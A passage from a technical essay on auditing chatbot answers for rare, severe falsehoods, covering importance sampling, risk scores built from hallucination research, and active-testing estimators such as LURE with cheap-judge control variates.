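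q(x) ∝ p(x) √(Σ c(s)² θ(s, x)).

Squaring the harm shifts sampling strongly toward rare, serious errors. Suppose one kind of query produces a 1,000-point falsehood once in 10,000 answers, and another produces a 1-point error once in four answers. The first kind has the lower expected harm, 0.1 points per answer against 0.25. But the square root of its expected squared harm is 10, against 0.5 for the second, so the auditor should sample it twenty times as heavily.

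The best scheme also depends on how long answers take to check. If an answer to query x takes t(x) minutes, the auditor gets the lowest variance for a fixed total of minutes by minimising (Σ p²θ/q)(Σ qt), and the same inequality gives q ∝ p√(θ/t). GUS's *Neyman allocation*, a glossary entry from Poland's statistics office, gives the same inverse-square-root rule for surveys. If flagged answers in the two-group audit take four times as long to check, perhaps because they need a doctor, their share of the checks falls from 22% to about 13%, though they still take up 37% of the checking time.

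A cheap automatic judge could label every answer, and the expensive judge could correct a sample of those labels. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how often to use the expensive judge. If the correction sample is random, the cheap judge helps only when its mean squared error is clearly below the variance of the true labels. This is hard to achieve when errors are rare. A cheap judge that catches every error but wrongly flags 1 answer in 1,000 has a mean squared error of 0.001, four times the variance of the labels in the two-group audit, so the auditor would do better to ignore it.

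The judge can still be useful if the auditor knows where it tends to be wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the auditor should then make each answer's chance of an expensive check proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that answer, and always check answers where that error exceeds a threshold. With this judge, the rule would concentrate the expensive checks on the answers the judge flags.

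### The limit set by errors in safe-looking queries

If the flagged group contained every severe falsehood, the auditor could check only that group. Flagged queries are 2% of the population, so the gain would be about 50-fold (1/0.02). The actual gain is 3.1-fold, and the difference comes entirely from the fifth of severe falsehoods that are among unflagged queries.

The *low-score region* consists of the queries that the risk score rates as safe. Let m be the share of all severe falsehoods that lie there (a single number, unrelated to the score m(x)). An auditor who oversamples risky queries draws these safe-looking ones no more often than users ask them, so q ≤ p throughout the region. The region's part of the variance sum is then at least

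Σ p²θ/q ≥ Σ pθ = mR.

A random sample has a sum of R, so the gain cannot be much more than 1/m. In the two-group audit, m is 0.000049/0.000249, or 0.197, so the ceiling is about 5. To approach it, the auditor would have to use nearly the whole budget on unflagged queries and somehow learn the flagged rate without sampling for it.

The next table keeps the overall rate at about 1 in 4,000 and the flagged group at 2% of queries, and varies only m.

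| Share of severe falsehoods that are unflagged (m) | Ceiling, 1/m | Gain from the best split | Share of checks on flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50 | 100% |
| 1% | 100 | 17 | 59% |
| 5% | 20 | 7.8 | 38% |
| 10% | 10 | 5.0 | 30% |
| 20% | 5 | 3.1 | 22% |
| 50% | 2 | 1.6 | 12.5% |

If one severe falsehood in a hundred escapes the flagging rule, the gain falls from 50 to 17. An auditor who promises a 50-fold gain is therefore claiming that the rule misses almost no severe falsehoods, but the audit will sample few of the unflagged queries where any missed ones would be.

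The limit also suggests that reducing missed falsehoods helps an auditor more than reducing false alarms. If a better rule catches the same falsehoods while flagging half as many queries, the gain rises only from 3.1 to 3.5. If the rule instead keeps flagging 2% of queries but misses half as many severe falsehoods, the gain rises to about 5.

### Effective sample size

Skewed weights reduce precision when the skew serves no purpose. Suppose the flagging rule is useless and flagged queries fail once in 4,000 answers, like all the others. An even split then multiplies the variance by 0.02²/0.5 + 0.98²/0.5, or 1.92. The auditor checks 10,000 answers and gets the precision of about 5,200 random ones. This is the *effective sample size*, which the auditor can calculate from the weights alone:

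nₑ = (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are the same and falls toward 1 when a single weight dominates. For large samples it is close to n/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the proposal distribution is from the target. Llorente and Martino show that this divergence equals the variance of the weights.

Owen shows how the effective sample size can collapse, using a software project with ten tasks that should take 15 days as planned. The tasks' actual durations are random, and the goal is to estimate the probability that the project takes more than 70 days. Quadrupling the average duration of all ten tasks produces many late projects, but 10,000 simulations have an effective sample size of only 4.9, and a single simulation carries 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks that determine the finishing date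 works much better. With 200,000 simulations, the effective sample size is about 7,500 and the variance is about 1,200 times lower than in plain simulation.

In the successful version, the effective sample size is under 4% of the simulations, although the estimate is extremely precise. As Owen cautions, the formula treats outcomes as unrelated to weights, whereas a good proposal is designed to give failures small weights. In the two-group audit, an even split has an effective sample size of 5,200 whether the flags are useless or excellent, but with the real flags its estimate is as precise as one from 24,000 random checks. The formula can also overstate how informative a sample is. An auditor who checks only flagged queries gives every answer the same weight and gets a perfect effective sample size of 10,000, even though 98% of the population goes unexamined.

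### How the required sample grows with the divergence

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a different measure of how far a proposal can stray. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the weight over the target distribution:

D = Σ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)].

Under fairly general conditions, an accurate estimate needs a sample of roughly e^D. Much larger samples are enough, but estimates from much smaller ones can be badly wrong. The rule is better for describing how the required sample grows with D than for choosing a sample size. Owen calculates that the theorem's constants would require a sample of more than 6 trillion times e^D for 95% confidence.

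Divergences add across independent features, so their effects on the required sample size multiply. Suppose half of all queries mention a number, and the auditor raises this to 90% of the sample. This adds 0.51 to D, which multiplies the required sample by 1.67. Skewing ten independent features this way multiplies it by 165, and skewing twenty multiplies it by about 27,000. The variance formula gives about 27,000 for only ten features. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that variance often exaggerates the sample needed, because extremely rare draws with extremely large weights can dominate it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar trade-off from skewing the model instead of the queries. Pushing the model harder toward harmful output gives riskier samples but noisier estimates.

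For a rare event, the estimate needs a small relative error, so the theorem uses the divergence D between the proposal and the distribution of the failures alone. In the two-group audit, e^D is about 4,000 for random sampling, 345 for an even split and 284 for sampling in proportion to risk. Sampling in proportion to risk minimises D, but by the variance formula it is no better than random sampling.

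Both results are correct because they measure different things. Sampling in proportion to risk leaves 1,968 checks for unflagged queries. In about 91% of audits, those checks find no errors, and the estimate is close to 0.02%, a fifth too low. In most of the rest, they find one error, and the estimate is about 0.07%, nearly three times the true rate. The scheme usually gets the order of magnitude right, which may be enough for some purposes, but its occasional large overestimates keep the variance high.

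*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the approximate threshold with an exact condition. The ratio of the estimate to the true rate converges to 1 if and only if w(x)/(nR) shrinks to zero for a typical failure. Each failure found adds w/n to the estimate, so w/(nR) is its effect relative to the true rate. The condition therefore requires that hardly any failures have enough weight to move the estimate noticeably on their own. With 10,000 checks, finding one unflagged error moves the estimate by 51% of the true rate under Neyman allocation, 79% under an even split and 200% under sampling in proportion to risk. Unflagged errors are a fifth of all severe falsehoods, so 10,000 checks are too few under any of these schemes.

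### When an overconfident score does worse than random sampling

Suppose the auditor gives flagged queries 99% of the budget, leaving 100 checks for unflagged ones. In 995 audits out of 1,000, those 100 checks find nothing, and the auditor reports a rate of about 0.02% based on 99 severe falsehoods, with an apparent relative error of 10%. In the other five, a single severe falsehood among the unflagged queries carries a weight of 98 and raises the estimate to about 1%, forty times the true rate. The estimate's true variance is nineteen times that of a random sample, but nearly every auditor would see a result that looks precise and stable. For this kind of reason, Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging an estimate by the variance of its own sample. A *defensive mixture*, which reserves a fixed share of the draws for the target distribution, would prevent such extreme weights.

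In experiments on classifiers, Sawade and colleagues found that targeted sampling sometimes beat random sampling and sometimes did worse. They trained a spam filter on older emails and estimated its error rate on newer ones, which was about 2.5%. They used the filter's own probabilities to choose which emails to check, and 70 checks gave about as accurate an estimate as 200 random ones. The method also worked on handwritten digits, but it did worse than random sampling with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that often gives probabilities far too close to 0 or 1. Naive Bayes made some of its mistakes with extreme confidence, so the method hardly ever selected them.

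*Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) reports the same weakness in schemes that use a model's probabilities unadjusted, especially when those probabilities are very high or very low, and uses an adjusted estimate instead. An auditor who uses a language model's confidence as the risk score faces the same problem when the model states a wrong dose with complete confidence.

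## Which queries are most likely to draw a severe falsehood?

A risk score saves much checking only if it separates queries whose risks differ greatly. Suppose a rule flags one query in ten and the auditor samples by the square-root rule. If flagged queries are twice as risky as the rest, each check gives as much precision as 1.01 checks on randomly chosen queries. The figure rises to 1.3 at ten times the risk and 3 at a hundred times.

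Most published tests count any falsehood, harmless or not, and cover models from 2025 or early 2026. Newer models probably make fewer errors, so the ratio of error rates between two kinds of query is a better guide for an auditor than either rate alone.

### Facts that are rare in training data

Some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone guess the next person's. From this, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a lower limit on the error rate of a *base model*, one that has learned to predict text but hasn't yet had the further training that turns it into a chatbot. Let N be the number of training examples, each a question with its answer. The *singleton rate* sr is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N. If the correct answers are random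 and independent, then with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies. For birthdays, E is 364. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration, the model must get at least 18% of birthdays wrong.

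The singleton rate comes from Alan Turing's estimate that the chance of the next observation being new is roughly the share of observations that have occurred only once. If a fifth of the examples occur only once, about a fifth of later questions will concern facts the model has never seen, and it can only guess. An earlier version of the argument, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), didn't include questions or the option of declining to answer.

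How readily a model declines to answer greatly affects how often it is wrong. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of them and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong, although it was right about as often (22% against 24%). A model is less likely to know obscure facts, but its later training determines how often it guesses. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know".

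A fact's obscurity predicts errors less well when a model reasons before answering. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether each model had stored a fact by asking it to complete the original passage, and whether it could recall the fact by asking questions about it. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Reasoning first narrowed that gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

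*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. In the paper's own short-question experiment, models invented answers more often about obscure real artworks and papers than about fictitious ones, where they tended to decline to answer. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real but obscure item leaves some trace in the training data, enough to prompt a guess. However, in *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), the largest models tested still made things up on 85% of prompts about nonexistent code packages.

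Rarity hardly mattered in one medical task. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.04 between how often a medical concept appears in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and how often models invent a code for it. A concept's frequency in hospital notes may poorly reflect its frequency in the models' training data, but an auditor would probably have to rely on a similar substitute.

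Popular subjects can account for most errors even if a model answers questions about them more accurately. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), LLaMA-3-8B, a small, older model, gave false answers to 94–95% of questions about the least popular subjects and 48% of those about the most popular. If users asked about the most popular subjects ten times as often as the least popular, about five-sixths of the errors in these two groups would concern the most popular subjects.

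### Numbers, dates and citations

A guess at a DOI, the string of characters that identifies a published paper, is almost never right, whereas a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. In the studies that *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews, titles are the most accurate part of a model's citations and DOIs are the least accurate. Volume and page numbers are difficult for every model.

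Rates of bad citations vary widely between models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that 11.4% of citations from GPT-5-mini and 56.8% from Claude Haiku 4.5 were fabricated. *GhostCite* (2026) found rates from 14% to 95% across 13 models, with GPT-5 at 51%, and no consistent effect from online search.

Fan and colleagues did find that search had a large effect. They asked models difficult questions, followed each with two more, and required citations throughout. Their automated judge opened the cited sources to check whether they supported the claims. On research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share of claims that the source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Even with search, a genuine citation is therefore weak evidence that the claim attached to it is right.

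Unsourced numbers are a weaker warning sign than they look. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 orthodontic questions to five models and flagged 53 of the 500 answers for unsupported figures. They judged the figures wrong in nine answers and acceptable but unsourced in 36, and could not settle the other eight. But they classed all nine wrong answers as clinically consequential, because the errors could change a patient's treatment.

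### False premises and leading prompts

A question can contain a false claim, as in "Why does this vitamin cure diabetes?" A model trained to be helpful may supply the explanation the user seems to want. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, worded each of about 13,000 claims in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence. Models with reasoning turned on failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims overall, and 37–70% under the strongest wording. Reasoning raised accuracy by 2 to 11 points but also made the models less likely to stay neutral, so their wrong answers endorsed the false claim more firmly.

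Real patients' questions cause the same problem. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), GPT-5 pointed out a false assumption in 88% of 100 such questions, but in 73% it also gave information that accepted one. A judge that checks only for a correction would pass many of these answers.

Earlier errors in a conversation can act as false premises too. Fan and colleagues found that 3–20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. Error rates rose over the conversation in subjects that required citations but fell in coding, where follow-up questions tended to be narrower.

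Allaf and Ozcan give the clearest figures for serious errors. They found clinically consequential statements in 26.7% of answers to questions that mentioned something fictitious and in 1.8% of other answers, a ratio of about fifteen. The true ratio is probably smaller, because their coding rules counted an invented treatment protocol only when the question contained a fictitious element.

Even a fifteenfold ratio saves few checks if false premises are common or hard to spot. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) labelled 100 WildChat questions and found false premises in about 13%. With perfect detection, that share and a ratio of fifteen would make each check as informative as about 1.5 random checks.

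However, detection of false premises is far from perfect. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 94% of the false premises but also 24% of the true ones. At those rates, each targeted check is worth about 1.2 random checks. On cancer questions, it rejected 69% of the true premises, so targeting saves almost no checks. Asking a model directly whether a question is sound works no better. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's average soundness rating was 0.93 for questions with true premises and 0.84 for those with false ones.

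### Medicine, law and other specialist subjects

Specialist questions involve obscure facts and exact figures, and the users who ask them can't easily spot a mistake. The next table shows the error rates that Fan and colleagues measured in four subjects.

| | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| The same with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
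| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| The same with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

The coding figures are shares of answers, and the others are shares of individual claims. Without search, Opus 4.5 did far worse in medicine than in law. With search, its error rates in all four subjects were between 29% and 33%, so the subject hardly predicted the error rate. These rates are all far above what ordinary users would see, because the questions were meant to be hard and even a true claim counted as an error if its source didn't support it.

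By contrast, two studies of ordinary patient questions found no serious errors. In *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, 16 of 120 answers contained an inaccuracy, but clinicians rated none as a moderate or high safety risk. GPT-5.4 Thinking made no errors in 24 answers, while DeepSeek-V3.2 made errors in nine. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, which includes ChatGPT-5.6-Sol, reports only minor safety problems. These samples are too small to show that serious errors are rare. By the rule of three, finding none in 120 answers is still consistent with a rate of up to about 2.5%.

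Doctors' questions about real patients look riskier. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested models on cases that generalists had sent to specialists for advice. Depending on the model, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a necessary test. An audit of falsehoods would miss most of them, because an answer can omit a crucial step without stating anything false.

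### Complaints, uncertainty and disagreement

A user's next message may reveal an error. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's behaviour rules, which cover much more than falsehoods. In one case, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources, described a different earthquake, and insisted there was no evidence of a recent one in the user's area.

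A user's worsening mood is therefore a good way to discover kinds of failure, but a poor basis for oversampling. If conversations that turn sour carry twice the risk, oversampling them gains at most 3%, however common they are. Unlike the user flags behind OpenAI's factuality test, the signal doesn't require users to realise that the model was wrong, but it still misses those who calmly believe a false answer. If the auditor replays the query on a new model, the user's complaint is still about the old model's answer.

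Asking a model the same question several times can expose guessing without help from users. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. An auditor can measure this disagreement without knowing the right answer. But if a model learned something false, or follows a user's false premise, its answers may all agree. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) argues similarly that agreement on a diagnosis shows which answer the model favours over its alternatives, which may not be the most clinically likely one.

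The probabilities that a model assigns to its own words have similar weaknesses. The same paper describes a wrong diagnosis of "anticholinergic toxicity". The model was unsure of the first fragment of the phrase, but the remaining fragments were easy to predict from it, so the average probability was 0.754. The lowest probability would have been a better warning than the average. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) removed clinical information from 500 medical questions. Accuracy fell, but the models' confidence didn't fall accordingly, so confident errors increased.

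A model's confidence can be most misleading on obscure facts, where errors are common. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines wrong answers to which small models assigned a probability of at least 95%. When Mistral-7B made such errors about obscure facts, the first word fragment of the correct answer was missing from its top 100 candidates about a third of the time.

An auditor may learn more from a model's written reasoning than from its final answer. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which models had endorsed a false claim, and found uncertainty expressed in the reasoning for 57% of them. They didn't report how often such doubts accompany correct answers, so it isn't clear how well doubts would distinguish false answers from correct ones.

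### Do common errors and severe errors coincide?

The best available evidence suggests that the queries likely to draw any falsehood only partly overlap with those likely to draw a severe one. Allaf and Ozcan found some kind of hallucination in 89.8% of their 500 answers, but clinically consequential ones in only 13.0%. Most of the other hallucinations involved citations that they couldn't verify. The five models' overall hallucination rates ranged from 73% to 100%, while their rates of consequential errors ranged only from 10% to 16%. A score trained on all errors would mostly predict where models cite badly.

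Consequential errors were also much more concentrated in particular questions than hallucinations overall. The intra-class correlation, which measures how similar the five models' results were on the same question, was 0.83 for consequential errors and 0.07 for hallucinations of any kind. This is encouraging for oversampling, which works best when risk is uneven. However, some of the concentration comes from the coding rules, and the study used its own definition of a consequential error. Under the alternative definitions it tested, the ratio of all hallucinations to consequential errors ranged from about 2 to 8.

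*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) gives some support to the opposite view, that difficult questions attract both kinds of error. Wang graded the answers of 21 open-weight models to 10,000 questions for severity of error, on a scale from 0 to 4. Harder questions produced more errors at every level of severity. A formula fitted to errors on easy questions underpredicted the number of severe errors on hard ones for 17 of the 21 models. But the top grades are for confident invention, so a made-up film credit could score as high as a made-up drug dose. The study also warrants caution because it has a single author and failed several of its preregistered tests.

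AI systems can give harmful advice in routine medical care, even when the query involves no trick or obscure subject. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study in sixteen Kenyan primary-care clinics, where a model gave actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of patient encounters. Almost half of these harmful recommendations were for inappropriate medication. Clinicians fully or partly accepted the harmful advice in 59% of cases, but follow-up found no resulting injuries.

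None of these studies measures the distribution of severe falsehoods across a chatbot's ordinary traffic. Until an auditor has such data, it's safer to make separate predictions of the chance of an error and the harm it would cause.

### From predictors to a risk score

The score for query x can be a product of two probabilities:

m(x) = P(false answer) × P(severe, given that the answer is false).

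Suppose a model answers a question about an obscure film falsely 30% of the time, but only 1 in 100,000 of those falsehoods is severe, which gives a score of 0.000003. Suppose also that 0.2% of its answers to a routine question about a dose are false, and a fifth of those are severe. That score is 0.0004, about 130 times as high, so by the square-root rule the auditor should sample the dose question about 12 times as often.

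Splitting the score also makes it easier to fit. At 1 severe falsehood in 4,000 answers, 10,000 random labels include only two or three, too few to estimate the effects of several features. Ordinary errors are much more plentiful. The auditor can fit the first probability with logistic regression,

log[P/(1 − P)] = b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + bₖzₖ,

where the z's are features such as the page views of the least-known name in the query, whether it asks for a number, its subject, and how much repeated answers disagree. The fitting procedure chooses the b's that make the observed labels most probable. If the labels come from a skewed sample, each needs its importance weight.

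To estimate the second probability, experts can grade how harmful plausible wrong answers would be, without waiting for a model to give them. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), for example, clinicians graded deliberately wrong medical recommendations on a World Health Organization scale from no harm to death. When two raters disagreed, the study used the more severe grade.

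The auditor should then test the score's calibration on labels not used to fit it, by sorting queries into bands and comparing the predicted and observed rates in each. A score that is ten times too high for every query does no harm, because the constant cancels when the auditor scales the sampling probabilities to the budget. Errors in the ratios between bands do matter, and the lowest band is the hardest to check. In the two-group audit, 5,000 flagged answers would confirm a predicted rate of 1% to within about 0.28 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The auditor would need 60,000 unflagged answers, none containing a severe falsehood, to confirm with the same confidence that the unflagged rate is no higher than 1 in 20,000.

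Calibration tests can be unstable even for common errors. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* uses separate sets of data to train a detector of false premises, tune its threshold, certify that its error rate is at most 15%, and test it. One model failed certification with 8 errors in 77 cases, although its error rate in the final test was only 6.6%. Across repeated random splits, certification succeeded only about half the time.

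Finally, the auditor turns the scores into inclusion probabilities:

πᵢ = min(1, max(f, c√mᵢ)).

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to the number of checks in the budget. The floor f guarantees every query some chance of selection, however safe it looks.

### What a poor score costs

Suppose the score in the two-group audit is accurate for flagged queries but puts the unflagged rate at 1 in a million, when the true rate is 1 in 20,000. The log holds 10 million queries, so a random sample of 10,000 would give each query a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. The table compares sampling by this score without a floor, sampling by the same score with a floor of half that chance (1 in 2,000), and the best split.

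| | Poor score, no floor | Poor score, floor of 1 in 2,000 | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on flagged queries | 6,700 | 5,100 | 2,200 |
| Checks on unflagged queries | 3,300 | 4,900 | 7,800 |
| Errors that one unflagged find stands for | 2,980 | 2,000 | 1,260 |
| Equivalent random checks | 16,000 | 24,000 | 31,000 |

The score is wrong by a factor of fifty for 98% of queries. Without a floor, this error reduces precision to about half of what the best split would give. The floor recovers about half of the lost precision.

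The weights keep the estimate unbiased in all three cases. Without a floor, for example, an unflagged error is included in only one audit in 2,980, but it counts as 2,980 errors when it is. The estimate would be biased if the auditor reported the score's prediction of 1 in a million as the error rate among unflagged answers, instead of using the score only to choose which answers to check.

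## Can the sample be redirected while the audit is running?

A fixed risk score does not reflect what the auditor learns during the audit. If the first thousand checks show that most severe falsehoods concern children's doses, the auditor may want to use the remaining checks on such queries. In *active testing*, the auditor revises the sampling probabilities as labels come in, always before the next draw, and weights each answer using the probability in force when it was drawn. The estimate stays unbiased, but for very rare errors the revisions improve its precision less than one might hope.

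### One check at a time

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method in its current form. The auditor starts with a *pool* of unlabelled queries, such as a log, and a *surrogate*, a second model that predicts the loss on each query. The loss is the number the auditor wants to average, here 1 for a severe falsehood and 0 otherwise. The auditor turns each prediction into an *acquisition score* and draws one unchecked query at random, with probability proportional to its score. The judge labels the answer. The auditor saves the label and the probability of that draw, retrains the surrogate with the new label, and draws again until the budget runs out.

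Kossen and colleagues used the expected loss as the acquisition score. For severe falsehoods, this samples in proportion to risk, which is no more precise than random sampling. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses the square root of the expected squared loss, which for severe falsehoods is again the square-root rule.

### Weights for a shrinking pool

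In a hypothetical pool of four answers, A is a severe falsehood and B, C and D are fine, so the true rate is 25%. The auditor checks two different answers. The surrogate gives A the highest risk score, so the first draw picks A with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If the first draw misses A, the second picks it with probability 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. A therefore appears in 93% of samples and makes up half of each one, so the unweighted falsehood rate averages 47% over repeated audits.

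Ordinary importance weights, 1/(Nq) for a pool of N, overcorrect and give an average of 16%. A leaves the pool once the auditor has checked it, so the second draw can't select it and contributes nothing.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, fix this by adding back what the auditor already knows. Let fₘ be the label from draw m and qₘ the probability with which that draw picked its answer. Each draw then gives its own estimate of the rate:

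aₘ = fₘ/(N qₘ) + (1/N) Σ fₜ, with the sum over the earlier draws t < m.

The first part equals, on average, the unchecked answers' contribution to the rate, and the second is exactly the checked answers' contribution. Their sum equals R on average regardless of the earlier draws, so the surrogate can use all the earlier labels to set the next probabilities.

Any average of these estimates is unbiased too, as long as the auditor fixes the coefficients in advance. Equal coefficients give early draws too much influence. Farquhar and colleagues choose coefficients that even this out, and the result is the *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, or LURE. For M checks,

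R̂ = (1/M) Σ vₘ fₘ, where vₘ = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] · [1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1].

If every unchecked answer has the same chance of selection, every vₘ is 1 and LURE is the plain average. In the four-answer pool, LURE gives 28.6% when A is drawn first, 21.4% when A is drawn second and zero when A isn't drawn. These outcomes have probabilities of 70%, 23.3% and 6.7%, so the expected estimate is exactly 25%. With 10,000 checks from a log of 10 million, the pool hardly shrinks, so vₘ is close to the ordinary weight.

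As with a fixed proposal, every unchecked answer needs some chance of selection at every draw. Farquhar and colleagues guarantee this with a defensive mixture, which makes a small share of the draws uniformly at random. The auditor must also set M beforehand, because it appears in every weight.

### Savings when errors are common

In Kossen and colleagues' 2021 experiments on image classifiers, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two of the simpler image collections, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes. The surrogate was an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks. Using the classifier's own uncertainty instead could do worse than random sampling, as it did for a network trained on only 250 images. A random forest, a quite different kind of model that takes little compute, did best there, apparently because its mistakes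 differed from the network's.

Bad guesses early in an audit continue to distort the estimate, because each answer keeps the weight from its own draw. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) avoid weights altogether in *Active Surrogate Estimators*. Their estimate is the surrogate's predicted loss, averaged over the whole pool, and they use the labels only to train the surrogate. They tested it on a digit classifier that had seen no sevens in training, with a pool of 60,000 digits that included sevens. Over 100 runs, the new estimate had a smaller average error than LURE or random sampling. LURE's error sometimes jumped when an ambiguous or mislabelled digit carried a large weight. In a second test, on three image collections, the surrogate's estimate beat LURE without using any test labels, because the surrogate had already learned enough from the training data.

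An auditor of severe falsehoods should be wary of that last result. If the surrogate underestimates the error rate among unflagged queries, its estimate stays too low until the audit finds an error among them. LURE would still be right on average, even if it used the same surrogate to choose its sample.

In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation the method needs enough to make it practical for language models. Their surrogate is a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and they never update it. They estimated the average loss of Llama-2 models on four tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, with up to 400 labels. The median reduction in squared error compared with random sampling was 32%, so random sampling would have needed about one and a half times as many labels to be as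 accurate. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked for a model ten times its size.

One combination failed, in which the larger model was both surrogate and target on the film reviews. Berrada and colleagues found that 75% of the 45 reviews with the highest loss had the wrong label. The model had confidently given the right answer on these, so the wrong labels produced enormous losses. Removing the suspect reviews solved the problem. An auditor can't safely remove such cases, because a confident answer that contradicts the judge may be the kind of falsehood the audit is meant to find.

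LURE also did badly on questions that models answer by writing text instead of picking a label. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* tested two versions of LURE, and neither beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. The paper attributes this to the weights, which magnify every mismatch between the surrogate and the model under test. Its own method, Neyman allocation between groups of questions, saved 15% to 28% of the labels.

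### Predicting every label first

Active testing can also choose the sample on which an expensive judge corrects a cheap one. Let gᵢ be the cheap label for answer i and ḡ the average over the pool. For any number λ,

R = (1/N) Σ [fᵢ − λ(gᵢ − ḡ)],

because the differences gᵢ − ḡ add up to zero. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues apply the LURE weights to the whole bracket. With λ = 0 this is plain LURE. With λ = 1 it is essentially the cheap judge's rate plus a weighted average of that judge's mistakes on the checked sample. Statisticians call the subtracted term a *control variate*. For a fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased however bad the cheap judge is. The best λ cuts the variance by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the estimate and the control variate.

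The best proposal also changes, because the ideal acquisition score is now the size of the bracketed term instead of the size of the loss. With λ = 1, the auditor should therefore sample where the cheap judge is likely to be wrong, as in Angelopoulos and colleagues' rule. Suppose a cheap judge in the two-group audit catches 90% of severe falsehoods and raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 of the other answers, with the same rates for flagged and unflagged queries.

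| | Share of answers | Severe falsehoods | Cheap judge wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged query, alarm | 0.02% | 90% | 10% |
| Flagged query, no alarm | 1.98% | 1 in 990 | 1 in 990 |
| Unflagged query, alarm | 0.10% | 4.3% | 96% |
| Unflagged query, no alarm | 97.9% | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

An auditor who ignores the control variate should sample alarms on flagged queries 4.6 times as heavily as alarms on unflagged queries, because far more of the alarms on flagged queries are real. An auditor who uses the control variate with λ = 1 should instead sample alarms on unflagged queries three times as heavily as those on flagged queries, because the cheap judge is nearly always wrong when it raises an alarm on an unflagged query.

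For rare errors, however, the cheap judge is much more useful for choosing the sample than for correcting the estimate. Without the judge, the best split made each check worth 3.1 random ones. If the auditor uses its alarms only to choose which answers to check, each check is worth 24. Subtracting the cheap labels in full (λ = 1) lowers this to 18, since more than four in five alarms are false. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) implies that this judge's false alarms would add forty times as much variance as its misses to a correction based on random checks. If the auditor checks answers at random and uses the best λ, about 0.18, each check is worth only 1.2 random checks without the correction.

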